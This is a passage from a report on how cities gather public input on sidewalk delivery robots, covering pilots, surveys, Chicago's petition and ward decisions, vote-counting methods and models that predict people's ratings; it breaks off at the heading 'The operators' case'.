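Urbanism Next's *Piloting Sidewalk Delivery Robots in Pittsburgh, Miami-Dade county, Detroit, and San Jose* concludes from the four pilots that events and demonstrations engage residents best, that pilots should begin with low-stakes deliveries, and that city-level control is valuable while the technology is immature. Urbanism Next (2022) also announced that the pilots had informed city regulatory practices, but searches found no specific rule that any of the four communities changed as a result. Searches also found no separate account of what Miami-Dade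 residents wanted. Pittsburgh's options were limited because Pennsylvania had already legalised the robots and restricted what cities could do about them.

The safety record is also unclear. Carey reports 3,000 completed trips across the four pilots without a reported pedestrian safety incident, but Weinberg and colleagues list 17 incidents in Pittsburgh alone, including a collision with a seated café customer. Perhaps the customer wasn't counted as a pedestrian because they were seated. Even a perfect record over 3,000 trips would leave some doubt. If robots hurt someone on an average of one trip in 1,000, there would still be about a 5% chance of no injuries in 3,000 trips (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). On a street with 100 trips a day, that rate would mean an injury about every ten days.

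### What people say and what they do

More than 80% of the people surveyed in San José said they felt safe or very safe around delivery robots, and more than 90% reacted positively to them. The students also watched the robots for 12 hours and saw less comfortable encounters. The robots kept stopping and starting, seemingly at random, and people walked around them or changed direction far more often than the robots moved around people.

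These results don't contradict each other, because the survey asked about safety, not about who should give way. Many respondents had also never seen a delivery robot in person.

In Pittsburgh, a woman stopped to photograph a robot, and her two dogs began barking at it. She stepped into the street to keep them away from the robot, and a cyclist swerved around her. She then told the observer how curious she was about what the robot was delivering. An interviewer might have recorded her as a friendly, interested resident. The incident log would probably have missed the episode, because logs like this are better at capturing mistreatment of robots than the problems robots cause for people. In 13 of its 17 incidents, people kicked, overturned or vandalised robots.

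People's reactions to a robot in trouble are also hard to interpret. In San José, robots got stuck nine times and tipped over three times in nine hours of observation, and bystanders rescued them every time. People in Pittsburgh helped less consistently. One man posed his dog for a photograph beside a stuck robot and then left without freeing the robot, while a woman lifted another robot free and patted it. Near the end of the pilot, stuck robots began sounding a siren and displaying a request for help, and people seemed more willing to help them.

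People who help a robot haven't necessarily agreed to look after it. They may find it charming to rescue one twelve times in nine hours when there are only a few robots. At the same rate per robot, 50 robots working ten hours a day would need about 670 rescues a day. Newer robots may get stuck less often, but a city should still count rescues, because a small pilot can hide how much unpaid work a large fleet would require.

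The Pittsburgh interviews add little to this because Weinberg and colleagues spoke to only eight pedestrians and don't report average ratings. One of the eight, a wheelchair user, gave the robots the top score for safety because they stopped until she had moved. But some wheelchair users in Han and colleagues' interviews feared that a robot would stop exactly where they needed to go. Both could be right, since she had met the robot in a crosswalk and the others were thinking of narrow sidewalks.

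### Working out what a robot is for

Pedestrians in Pittsburgh often tried to explain the robots to each other. One woman said they carried pizza, and a painter had heard that they delivered mail for the post office. A construction worker complained that a robot had gone up and down the street all day without making a delivery. He was probably right, because nearly all the deliveries were simulated, but the public didn't know that.

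*Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) describes two trash barrels on wheels, one for recycling and one for other waste, that moved around a busy Manhattan plaza for ten hours over two weeks in 2022. Hidden operators steered the barrels, and the researchers deliberately provided no signs to explain them. The researchers identified 274 interactions on video and interviewed 65 individuals or groups.

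Some people thought the barrels were a joke or an art project. They asked few technical questions but wanted to know who owned the robots, why they were there and who would see the video. Fourteen people raised privacy concerns about the cameras. One man asked passers-by who was responsible and then pulled a barrel over.

Bu and colleagues conclude that people usually work out why a robot is there before they work out how to deal with it. If so, a pilot can't fully separate questions about how a robot should behave from questions about whether it should be there at all. Someone who thinks a robot barrel is spying on the plaza may object to how it approaches a table, however polite the approach.

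The operators had brief instructions to avoid bumping into people and furniture, respond to requests, and offer the barrel when it seemed appropriate, such as when someone was finishing a burger. They had to improvise the rest, without live video or sound from the robots. When one barrel got stuck, the other bumped it free, and a bystander asked whether they were fighting. People also read meaning into accidents. They took a wobble on uneven ground as a "yes", and one girl thought a delay meant the robot was refusing her trash.

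This kind of study is good for finding situations that a robot's designers haven't thought of. It is a poor test of any particular behaviour, because different operators handled the robots differently. The interviews also give too favourable a picture, because people who disliked the robots tended to leave or refuse to talk, according to Bu and colleagues.

### When robots are no longer new

Most people in the New York study were meeting the robots for the first time. Cheon and Shin instead chose their two Seoul districts because delivery robots had already run there for more than a year. They stayed with the robots through the working day and saw reactions change from hour to hour. Office workers heading to lunch complained that a robot was in the way, but some patted it as they returned. Interviews held only before lunch would have made the robot seem much less popular.

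Walking with the robots also let the researchers talk to people they had just observed. When a woman handing out leaflets told a robot to move along quickly, they interviewed her about it while waiting at a traffic light. The researchers also noticed that the robots honked at people but not at dogs, banners or other robots. Residents might well have a view on this. But who people think is asking affects whether they answer. One delivery rider at first told the researchers to leave him alone because he thought they were missionaries.

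Cheon and Shin describe their findings as partial because their paper is mainly about the method. They also didn't observe the same streets when the robots were new, so they can't show how much reactions had changed.

### Whether findings apply in another country

The comparison of Germany and Japan by Zeng and colleagues gives cities a reason to be cautious about relying on pilots in Seoul or Pittsburgh instead of running their own, although it was an online survey and nobody met a robot. They showed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan the same picture of a cleaning robot about a metre high, with a description of an encounter.

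Acceptance was only 0.3 points higher in Germany on the seven-point scale, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The countries differed more on whether the robot seemed physically threatening, with averages of 3.27 in Japan and 2.52 in Germany. Acceptance also seemed to depend on different things in each country. It was directly linked to usefulness, interest and anger in Germany, and to trust, surprise and fear in Japan.

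Zeng and colleagues used a statistical method that tries to infer causes from a single survey. They allowed acceptance to be only an effect, so the method couldn't have found that accepting robots makes people trust them more. A pilot could test the results more directly, for instance by checking whether having robots approach more slowly reduces fear and raises acceptance in Japan.

### Consent

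Researchers can't ask bystanders for consent in advance, because they don't know who will walk past. The Pittsburgh researchers got consent from the people they interviewed but not from those they only observed, and they hoped to go unnoticed. The New York researchers asked people for consent after those people had interacted with a barrel. The university's ethics board allowed this because the risk was minimal, the study wouldn't have been feasible otherwise, and asking afterward wouldn't harm participants' rights or welfare. The researchers didn't ask people who were only incidentally involved. They acknowledge that hiding the operators was arguably deceptive.

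Asking people afterwards gives them some control over the recording, but by then they have already encountered the robot. Signs would warn them, but could also change the behaviour the researchers want to see. The checklist by Liang and colleagues recommends visible signs about data protection and a way for people to contact the researchers, for example to have their data removed. A sign can give this information without explaining how the robot will behave. Researchers know where to find shopkeepers, residents and street cleaners, so they can also tell them about the pilot weeks ahead.

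None of this amounts to consent to the robot itself. A pedestrian can refuse an interview, but may have no other sidewalk to use.

### People who stay away

Observers can't count people who avoid a street because of the robots. Suppose 100 wheelchair users normally pass through each week. After the robots arrive, 30 choose another route, and 7 of the other 70 have trouble getting past. Observers would find that robots caused problems for 10% of wheelchair users, although the robots affected 37%.

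Weinberg and colleagues rarely saw people using wheelchairs, canes or other mobility aids. Their observations began with the pilot, so they can't tell whether such people were avoiding the robots or had seldom used those streets anyway. A city can find out by counting pedestrians who use mobility aids before the robots arrive and on a similar street without robots. It should also ask disability organisations whether their members have changed their routes.

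### Pilots that promote the robots

Operators have good reasons to start a pilot under easy conditions, but those conditions also make a good result more likely. In Pittsburgh, many routes used wide or quiet sidewalks, and the robots did not go out in heavy rain or snow. Weinberg and colleagues saw no collisions or near-collisions and think the small number of pedestrians was part of the reason.

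Novelty can also make people's first reactions to robots more positive than their later ones. In San José, the most common reaction was to take a picture. In ride trials of self-driving vehicles, excitement faded quickly. Some problems may also fade, such as families blocking the sidewalk to look at a robot. A city should therefore measure reactions again after several months.

Such pilots may serve partly to get residents used to a decision that someone else has already made. Pittsburgh's was partly meant to prepare city staff for robots that state law already allowed, and people interviewed in San José thought the robots were inevitable. But pilots can also produce unfavorable results, as Pittsburgh's did when it revealed that hardly anyone ordered a delivery. They don't always win people over either, as the petition against Chicago's pilot shows. A pilot is a real test if its results could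 lead the city to remove the robots, and residents can judge this only if the city says beforehand what those results would be.

### What to fix in advance

A city could settle the following before the first robot arrives. The numbers are only examples.

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Count pedestrians for two weeks beforehand, including people with wheelchairs, canes and strollers |
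| Measures | Record how often someone steps into the road to avoid a robot, how long curb ramps stay blocked and how often bystanders rescue a robot |
| Stopping conditions | Pause the pilot after any injury, or if robots block curb ramps for more than five minutes three times in a month |
| Who decides | Give a city official the power to order a pause without the operator's agreement |
| Data | Give the city the full incident log, limit who can see video and set a date for deleting it |

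People who would be stuck behind a robot should help set the time limit for moving it. Pittsburgh's disability task force objected to a rule that gave companies up to an hour to move a scooter blocking a sidewalk. A wheelchair user who can't get past may find an hour unreasonable, even if it seems reasonable to the company sending out a van.

The limits should apply to each street rather than each trip. If a company doubles its fleet and the robots block ramps on the same share of trips, residents find the ramp blocked twice as often.

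Rules about data also require a choice between interests. San José's ban on recording protected privacy, but it would have left the city without video if a pedestrian and the operator had disagreed about a collision. A city could let robots keep a short clip of each incident and delete everything else. It may also want robots to collect data for its own use. The NJ Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center notes that robots' sensors could find damaged or obstructed sidewalks, and that a pilot in Hoboken, New Jersey, aims to collect accessibility data. Such data could help wheelchair users, but a city should tell people about this data collection before the pilot begins.

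## Combining the answers and programming the robot

After a survey, workshop or pilot, an organiser may have hundreds of conflicting answers, but a robot that meets someone in a narrow space can do only one thing. Somebody has to choose a method for turning the answers into a behaviour, and different methods can produce different behaviours from the same answers.

### The elevator study

The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank that AJung Moon co-founded, surveyed people on one small question and used the answers to program a robot. The question was what a robot delivering mail should do when it needs an elevator but can't share it with someone who is already waiting for it or riding in it. Moon's group presented the idea as work in progress at We Robot, a conference on robot law and policy, in 2012, and the results a year later.

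Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014), which Moon wrote, describes the study. Eight people answered an online survey about twelve versions of the scene. The versions combined three kinds of person (empty-handed, carrying heavy items or in a wheelchair), two positions (outside the elevator or already inside) and two kinds of mail (urgent or not). For each version, respondents ranked four things the robot could do:

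- yield, and say that it will take the next elevator;
- stand by the elevator and do nothing;
- refuse to yield, say that it has urgent mail and ask the person to get out;
- talk to the person, explaining that its mission is urgent and asking if they are in a hurry.

The researchers identified the behaviours people found most and least appropriate in each version. They gave these results to a learning program, which tried out behaviours in each version. The program received its largest reward for choosing the most appropriate behaviour and its largest penalty for choosing the least appropriate, and it continued until it chose the best behaviour every time. Finally, the researchers programmed a PR2, a research robot made by Willow Garage, to detect which version was closest to the situation in front of it and act accordingly.

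When the mail was urgent, respondents thought that the robot should talk to the person and that doing nothing was the worst option. When it wasn't urgent, they wanted the robot to yield and thought refusing was worst. The most appropriate behaviour didn't depend on who the person was or where they stood.

A programmer could have written this result as a single rule: talk if the mail is urgent, and otherwise yield. Learning from rewards becomes useful only when there are too many situations to list. The winning behaviour for urgent mail was also incomplete, because none of the four options covered what the robot should do if the person replied that they were in a hurry too.

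Moon calls the survey a pilot, and eight people are far too few to show what the public wants. If the public were evenly split between two behaviours, at least five of eight randomly chosen people would favour the same one 73% of the time. A third of the scenarios involved a person in a wheelchair, but a random group of eight would probably include no wheelchair users.

The study showed that questionnaire answers can determine what a real robot does. Open Roboethics Institute's *If a robot can't share the elevator, should it yield?* told readers that their input directly affects how a robot behaves. This was true of the PR2, but the researchers chose the situations, the four behaviours and how to combine the rankings.

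### Three ways to count the same rankings

An invented example shows how much the way of combining rankings can matter. A delivery robot meets a pedestrian coming the other way on a narrow sidewalk. It can pass by squeezing through, stop and let the pedestrian get by, or reverse to a wider spot. A hundred people rank the three behaviours:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
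|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Pass | Stop | Reverse |
| 35 | Stop | Reverse | Pass |
| 20 | Reverse | Stop | Pass |

If the organiser counts only first choices, "pass" wins with 45, ahead of "stop" with 35 and "reverse" with 20.

The organiser could instead compare the behaviours two at a time. "Stop" beats "pass" by 55 to 45, because everyone who didn't put "pass" first put it last. "Stop" also beats "reverse" by 80 to 20, so it wins.

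A third method, the Borda count, gives two points for each first choice, one for each second choice and none for each third:

- stop: 45 × 1 + 35 × 2 + 20 × 1 = 135
- pass: 45 × 2 = 90
- reverse: 35 × 1 + 20 × 2 = 75

"Stop" wins again. "Pass" would lose even to "reverse" in a head-to-head vote, by 55 to 45. Counting first choices selects "pass" because its opponents split their votes between "stop" and "reverse", even though a majority likes "pass" less than either alternative.

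Counting first choices also makes the result depend on how the organiser words the list. If the list had separated passing on the left from passing on the right, the 45 votes might have split 25 to 20, and "stop" would have won with 35. In pairwise comparisons, "stop" would still beat each kind of passing by 55 to 45 if everyone who chose "stop" or "reverse" ranked both kinds last.

Pairwise comparison seems the best of these methods for shared spaces, where people can't easily avoid a behaviour they dislike. But it doesn't always produce a winner. If three equal groups ranked the behaviours pass-stop-reverse, stop-reverse-pass and reverse-pass-stop, each behaviour would lose to another by two to one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can always meet a short list of reasonable requirements. An organiser should therefore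 choose the method before seeing the answers, and publish the full rankings so that others can try different methods.

The organiser would also need more people. With a random sample of 100, the margin of error on a 55 to 45 result is about 10 percentage points, before allowing for people who would answer differently a week later.

Suppose ten of the 100 people use wheelchairs, and all ten are among the 20 who put "reverse" first. Counting first choices gives them the behaviour they like least, and the other two methods give them only their second choice.

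A person's second choice may be almost as bad for them as their last, but rankings don't show this because they record only the order of people's preferences, not how far apart they are. For example, on a sidewalk too narrow for a wheelchair and a robot side by side, a robot that stops still blocks the way. In a ranking, someone who slightly prefers "stop" to "reverse" counts as much as someone who can't get home if the robot stops.

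Giving wheelchair users extra votes would not be a good solution. Each of their rankings would have to count more than seven times as much as anyone else's for "reverse" to win under pairwise comparison or the Borda count. Few people would accept such a weight as fair, and it would also apply to questions where wheelchair users have no more at stake than others.

### Learning from ratings

Far more situations can arise on a street than the twelve in the elevator study, and nobody can ask the public about each one. Researchers therefore collect ratings of many example scenes and train a model to predict the ratings of scenes it hasn't seen. The model receives details of each scene, such as the number of people and how close they stand to the robot, and training adjusts it until its predictions are close to people's ratings.

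In *StARS*, Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026) used two such collections. In MannersDB+, people rated whether a robot in a simulated living room should do things like vacuum, carry drinks or start a conversation. SocNav1 covers how a robot should move around people, walls and objects.

Most earlier models predict one score for each action in a scene, which is in effect the average rating. The average may not match anyone's view. If one person rates vacuuming during a party 1 out of 5 and another rates it 5, the average is 3, although neither thinks it is moderately appropriate.

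StARS predicts a separate score for each person, using a method from the systems that recommend films. Such a system finds people whose past ratings resemble yours and assumes that you will like what they liked. In StARS, the robot's actions in a scene take the place of films. The predicted score is

score = *b* + *b*(person) + *b*(scene) + Σ (*p* × *s* + *h*) × *r*.

The three *b* terms are the general level of the scores, the person's tendency to rate everything high or low, and the scene's tendency to get high or low ratings. The sum runs over a set of hidden traits. For each trait, *p* is a number for the person, *s* for the scene, *h* for the scene's visible contents alone and *r* for the action. The program finds the numbers that best reproduce the known ratings, without being told what the traits mean. One trait might turn out to reflect unease about robots near children, for example.

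Suppose there is only one trait, the general level is 3, and the other *b* terms and *h* are zero. If *s* and *r* are both 1, a person with a *p* of 1 gets a predicted score of 4, and a person with a *p* of −1 gets 2. A model with no information about the rater would predict 3 for both.

The table shows the size of each collection and the correlation between the predictions and individual people's ratings. A correlation of 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. The ranges cover the models the researchers tried.

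| | MannersDB+ | SocNav1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of scenes | 9,238 | 9,280 |
| People who gave them | 444 | 12 |
| Average ratings per person | 21 | 773 |
| Correlation, same prediction for everyone | 0.28 to 0.31 | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| Correlation, personalised with StARS | 0.53 to 0.57 | 0.92 to 0.94 |

Personalising helped much more with household tasks, where people's tastes seem to differ widely, but the best personalised model's typical error was still about 1.1 points on a five-point scale, compared with about 1.3 without personalising. In SocNav1, a single prediction for everyone already worked well. However, its thousands of ratings came from only twelve people, so they are weak evidence about the public. People might largely agree about how a robot should move near them, which would be good news for designers of sidewalk robots, or these twelve might just have happened to agree.

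MannersDB+ has many more raters, but its scenes are all living rooms. Unlike a resident, who can tell a household robot when to vacuum, a pedestrian has no authority over a delivery robot. A model trained on living-room scenes also can't be expected to handle curb ramps or people running for a train.

*RobotEQ* (Fang, Lian and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of places, with 2,035 mostly computer-generated scenes. The largest category is shops, hospitality and other consumer services. At least three annotators judged whether each proposed behaviour was proper, and the majority decided. All the annotators held advanced degrees and had a background in AI, so they were hardly typical bystanders. Fang and colleagues also acknowledge that the group lacked cultural diversity.

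### Personalising for strangers

Ozbey and colleagues name public spaces among the settings where personalisation is essential, but their results don't show that it would work there. A delivery robot has no information about the next person on the sidewalk, whereas most of the people in their test had also supplied ratings for training, because the data were divided by rating rather than by person. With 21 ratings per person and 80% of the data used for training, the model was typically trained on about 17 of a person's ratings before it predicted the rest.

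To use such a model, the robot would have to recognise people and keep a record of their preferences, which many would see as surveillance. It could instead guess a stranger's preferences from their appearance, but that risks stereotyping. If two people with opposite preferences approach together, the robot still has to choose one behaviour.

Ozbey and colleagues suggest that a robot could start with existing ratings and then learn from how people respond, for example when they correct or interrupt it. This may work at home, but on a sidewalk, a robot that interpreted people stepping aside as approval would learn to keep going.

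For most encounters with bystanders, a single behaviour is probably better than a personalised one, because people can learn what to expect. It doesn't have to be the behaviour with the highest average rating, because a few people may find that one intolerable.

It is hard to guess where people will disagree. In *GRACE*, Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues (2024) asked small groups of people whether others would rate each of 100 household scenes similarly, and their guesses were no better than chance. One collection of scenes, MannersDB+, had only about three ratings per scene, which left it uncertain whether people agreed about a given scene. But the guesses were also no better than chance on an earlier collection, MannersDB, which had about 15 ratings per scene. Organisers therefore shouldn't rely on intuition to decide which questions are uncontroversial enough to skip.

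### Whether predictions could replace asking people

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are trained on a lot of text about how people behave in public. An organiser could ask one what the public thinks, at almost no cost.

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works for human behaviour. They combined 37 behaviours, such as singing or eating, with 15 situations, including an elevator, a park and a downtown sidewalk, to make 555 scenarios. The study also had 555 American participants, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked language models to estimate the average rating of every scenario.

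GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average and explained 89% of the variation between scenarios. The model was closer to the average than any of the 555 participants. Three later models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each came closer than at least 96% of participants.

The comparison favours the models because they were predicting the average, while the people were giving their own ratings. Suppose half the public rates a behaviour 3 and the other half rates it 7. A model that answers 5 matches the average exactly and every person is off by two points, so the model beats everyone. But an organiser who relied on it would not learn that the public was split. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they think their society accepts, which would make the comparison fairer. That may be true of familiar behaviour such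 as belching in church, but robots are too new to have settled norms.

Some of the models' mistakes were large. GPT-4.5 rated reading on a downtown sidewalk 7.64, while people rated it 4.45, perhaps because the people pictured someone walking without looking up. The models also tended to make errors in the same direction, so averaging several models' answers would remove only part of the error.

The participants were all American. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) draws on ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, and its title is its main finding. Relying on the models would be riskiest for a city in a country they represent poorly.

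Predicting people's views about robots is a harder test for language models. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (2024) repeated three studies with language models in place of people. GPT-4's answers correlated strongly with people's on what a robot should communicate in various situations (0.82) and on how desirable, intentional and surprising a behaviour was (0.83). But no model came close to predicting whether people judge robots and humans differently. This matters for sidewalk robots, because a model may wrongly judge a robot by the rules for how pedestrians should treat each other. The models also tended to rate behaviours as more desirable than people did, a bias that would favour a company seeking approval.

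In Fang and colleagues' more recent test, the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 73.9 out of 100 on judging robot behaviour, compared with 89.6 for humans. Some of its mistaken answers were too forceful, such as loudly scolding a child to keep them away from something dangerous. Newer models may do better, but newer versions didn't always score higher in this test.

Even a perfect prediction of the average would not replace asking people. It would leave out the ten wheelchair users in the sidewalk example, and it would give nobody a say. Researchers also can't check a prediction about a new kind of robot without asking some people.

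Language models can still make a survey cheaper. A city with 200 situations to consider could have a model predict the average answer for each, then ask people about 40 chosen at random and about every situation that could injure someone or block their way. If the predictions for the 40 are close to people's average answers, and people don't disagree much among themselves, the city could use the predictions for the remaining minor questions. Otherwise, it will know not to rely on the model before it programs any robots.

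### When common norms are unjust

A robot could still treat people unfairly even if everyone answers honestly, the sample is representative and the organiser counts the answers well. Lena Fiedler, a researcher at the Technical University of Berlin, makes this objection in *What's appropriate?!* She argues that if society systematically oppresses minorities, many widely accepted norms are themselves oppressive, and a robot that follows them will help to keep them in place.

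Fiedler also rejects two obvious ways of choosing a robot's manners. The first is to treat everyone alike, for example by always speaking German and calling people "sir" or "madam". But those are the norms of a particular group, even if members of the public helped to choose them. The second is to adapt to each person, but the robot might then speak German to an elderly woman and assume that a person of colour speaks English.

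It is unclear who should decide which norms are unjust. If designers may overrule the public whenever they disagree with it, consultation means little. Designers also usually work for the company that profits from the robot. Fiedler accepts that there is no final answer to what makes a norm just. Her objection is strongest where a norm harms particular people, and weak where it only coordinates behaviour, such as a rule that robots keep to the right, which oppresses nobody.

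One reply is to fix some values in advance and let the public choose only among options that respect them. Fiedler discusses a framework by Philip Brey and Brandt Dainow with six values: respect for human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency and accountability. These would rule out a robot that watches homeless people more closely than others, however many residents wanted it. But values this general can conflict. Fiedler infers from them that robots should not use personal data to change how they treat individuals, but also that they should help people with their unique needs, which can require such data. For example, a robot has to detect a wheelchair to give its user more room.

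Fiedler's other suggestion comes from Zhu and colleagues, who judge robots by whether they expand what people can do, such as stay healthy, play or spend time with others. On this view, a robot on a narrow sidewalk should be judged mainly by whether everyone can still get where they are going.

That question leads to protected minimums, which are specific limits that no vote can override. An engineer could program them in this order:

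1. List the behaviours available to the robot.
2. Remove any that would break a minimum.
3. Choose the remaining behaviour that the public ranked highest.
4. If nothing remains, move out of the way if possible and alert a human operator.

Suppose the sidewalk in the earlier example is 130 centimetres wide and the robot is 60, which leaves 70 centimetres. If a wheelchair user needs at least 90 centimetres, the robot can neither pass nor stop there, so it has to reverse. If a pedestrian needs only 60 centimetres, the robot can stop, as the majority prefers.

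Removing a behaviour is safer than deducting points from it. "Stop" led "reverse" by 60 points in the Borda count, so it would still have ranked above "reverse" after a 50-point penalty for blocking a wheelchair user.

However, the robot might fail to recognise a wheelchair. A city could avoid this risk by requiring 90 centimetres for everyone, which would also mean that the robot didn't have to classify people. But the robot would then reverse for every pedestrian on this sidewalk, although 80 of the 100 people preferred it to stop, and deliveries would take longer. These drawbacks seem acceptable if narrow stretches are rare. If they are common, the robot may be better suited to another street.

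Minimums protect people only from harms that somebody has thought of, and a company could set them too low. The people the minimums protect should therefore help to set them, as with the time limits in a pilot.

It also helps to collect reasons alongside votes. In their N-Reasons survey, Moon and colleagues found that acceptance of a robot seemed to depend on how much autonomy it had as well as how effective people thought it would be. Reasons can also suggest behaviours nobody had listed. When the Open Roboethics initiative asked whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink, one respondent proposed that it refuse once or twice and then obey, according to Robohub's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink?* Reasons can make predictions more accurate too. When Doğan and colleagues gave their model people's explanations as well as GPT-4o's estimates, the correlation between its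 predictions and people's ratings rose from 0.47 to 0.57.

Organisers can also compare public answers with ethical theories. Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, surveyed ordinary adults about a robot that sorts pills with an older person and one that plays a game with a child. They also asked ethics experts to apply theories such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics to the same scenarios. The public was cautious about deceiving an older person who was struggling with the pills, and most of the theories supported that caution. Such agreement is reassuring, though experts can share the prejudices of their time. Where the public and the theories disagree, the organiser at least knows which answers to examine more closely.

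People's reasons are most useful when a majority wants something that would harm a minority. If 60% of residents want a patrol robot to follow teenagers, it matters whether they mention a series of thefts or simply dislike teenagers. But an organiser who discards votes because of the reasons behind them has a lot of power over the result. The organiser should publish those reasons and the totals with and without the discarded votes, so that residents can judge whether discarding the votes was justified.

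## Carrying public input into permits and laws

A company that programs its robots to keep clear of wheelchairs can drop that rule in its next software update unless a permit or law forbids it. Residents who want lasting rules have several ways to press for them.

| Route | How people take part | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | A government publishes a proposal and invites comments | Favours organisations with staff to write replies |
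| Public hearing | People speak to officials before a decision | Leaves out anyone who can't attend at that hour |
| Advisory committee | Appointed members, such as disabled residents, comment on proposals | Officials choose the members and can overrule them |
| Local survey | A politician's office asks constituents | Respondents usually select themselves |
| Petition | Residents write a demand and collect signatures | People who disagree have nothing to sign |
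| Technical standard | Experts agree on definitions and tests, often after circulating a draft | Few pedestrians hear about the draft |

None of these guarantees that residents' answers will affect how a robot behaves. Officials may ask only whether robots should operate, or they may wait to ask until the robots have arrived.

### How the robots came to Chicago

Chicago's programme grew out of a trial at the University of Illinois Chicago. Starship had been running robots on the campus for more than a year when the university asked the city about extending the trial into the surrounding area, a city commissioner told Grocery Dive.

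In July 2022, Mayor Lori Lightfoot proposed an ordinance to let companies deliver food by robot on sidewalks and in crosswalks. The City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022) says that each company would need a two-year permit and have to stay within set zones. City departments would write the conditions. The transportation department wanted to know whether robots could safely replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". A working group had already concluded that a small pilot would keep Chicago competitive with other large cities. The announcement doesn't mention any survey or hearing of residents.

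The council approved the pilot that year, but Coco Robotics, the first company to deliver under it, didn't start until late 2024. Serve Robotics followed in September 2025 with 50 robots in 14 neighbourhoods. The city therefore had about two years after the vote to ask residents what rules they wanted before any company had a fleet to protect, but the main public responses on record came after the robots arrived.

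The council had another chance to review the pilot in May 2025. The city had described the permits as non-renewable, but McDevitt reported that a council committee considered renewing Coco's. The same agenda included a ban on selling intoxicating hemp in parts of two neighbourhoods. A resident annoyed by a robot would have had to follow licensing business closely to know when to speak up. The pilot now ends in May 2027 unless the council acts.

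### The petition and its incident reports

Josh Robertson, a *Star Wars* fan from the Lincoln Park neighbourhood, liked the robots at first. He told CBS News (*Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*) that he changed his mind when one came towards his family with its headlights on and they instinctively got out of its way. He started a petition in the summer of 2025.

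No Sidewalk Bots' petition, *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots* (2025), asks the city to pause the programme until it has released its findings on safety and disability access, held a public hearing on them and on the effect on local jobs, and set clear rules. Robertson had hoped for 250 signatures. He had more than 2,350 by 8 December, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots*, and about 3,700 by March 2026.

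Those signatures show that many people wanted a pause, but not what they wanted after it. Someone who would ban the robots and someone who would welcome them after a good safety report could both sign. The petition also doesn't propose specific rules, such as a speed limit or a minimum width. Most of its demands are for a fair process, so the city could meet them without changing the robots.

The form has an optional field for describing an incident. People had used it about 350 times by early December and more than 900 times by mid-February. In November, the most common complaint was that robots obstructed people, for instance by stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk. Other people described collisions, or trouble getting past robots with a wheelchair, walker or crutches. No Sidewalk Bots notes that some people used the field to express worries about surveillance, though news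 reports often treat every entry as an incident.

The companies' figures are much lower. Coco and Serve reported only a handful of safety incidents over nearly 30,000 miles of Chicago sidewalk in 2025, according to GovTech's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, reprinted from the *Chicago Tribune*. If all 350 entries on the petition described separate, real incidents, the rate would be about one every 85 miles, compared with about one every 6,000 miles if the companies had five incidents.

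Much of the gap probably comes from what each side counts. The permit requires companies to report injuries, and a robot that blocks a curb ramp usually injures nobody. Nobody has checked the petition's entries, and several may describe the same event. Even injuries can be disputed. A 33-year-old man said he needed stitches and a tetanus shot after tripping over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus. Serve said he had walked away with no visible marks, but it later processed a claim for him.

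Measuring how often robots cause problems would require comparing the petition's entries with the companies' logs. The city already reviews monthly reports from both companies, and in December 2025 it added a robot category to 311, its line for non-emergency complaints. Publishing both sets of records, with personal details removed, would meet part of Robertson's request and let residents check the companies' claims.

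### The 1st Ward meeting and survey

Each of Chicago's 50 wards elects one alderperson to the city council. In late 2025, the alderpersons for the 44th and 46th wards sent residents surveys about the robots. Bill Conway, whose 34th Ward was an early testing ground, told Axios he had received only a handful of questions about them.

The companies wanted to expand in the 1st Ward, which includes parts of the Wicker Park and Logan Square areas. Its alderman, Daniel La Spata, held an online meeting with both companies on 2 February 2026, where residents asked about accessibility, data collection and pedestrian safety. His office then circulated an online survey. Futurism's *You've Been Served* reports about 500 responses, of which "nearly 83 percent" strongly disagreed with letting the robots operate further into the ward. The alderman's newsletter of 10 February puts the figure at 83.7%.

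About 420 of the 500 respondents strongly opposed expansion. The two figures differ by about four people, so one may be an earlier count. Both include only people who strongly disagreed, so total opposition may have been higher.

In *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward*, La Spata (2026) announced that neither company would expand further into the ward, though Coco could stay in its pilot area east of Wood Street. He accepted that deliveries add to congestion but wanted the city to find other kinds of small vehicles to carry them.

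The survey can't show that 83.7% of the ward agreed with him. Chicago has about 2.7 million people, so an average ward has around 54,000, and fewer than one in 100 responded. Suppose only 35% of residents were strongly against expansion, the share who opposed delivery robots in the national poll that Alice 96.5 described. The survey would still have found 83.7% if 2.2% of those opponents and 0.23% of everyone else had answered it. It would have found about the same if 80% of the ward had been strongly opposed and both sides had been almost equally likely to answer. The usual margin of error, about 3 points here, doesn't help distinguish these possibilities.

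The survey is better evidence that several hundred people cared enough to object, and an alderman may reasonably weigh strong feelings as well as numbers. Stopping an expansion is also easy to reverse, because the companies could still expand if a later survey of randomly chosen addresses found that most people wanted the robots. A permanent citywide ban would need stronger evidence.

People who live east of Wood Street gained little from the decision. They could tell the alderman that they opposed expansion, but the robots they already encountered kept operating. The survey result changed where robots could go, but La Spata's announcement included no new rule about how robots should pass people, where they should wait or when they should give way.

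### The operators' case

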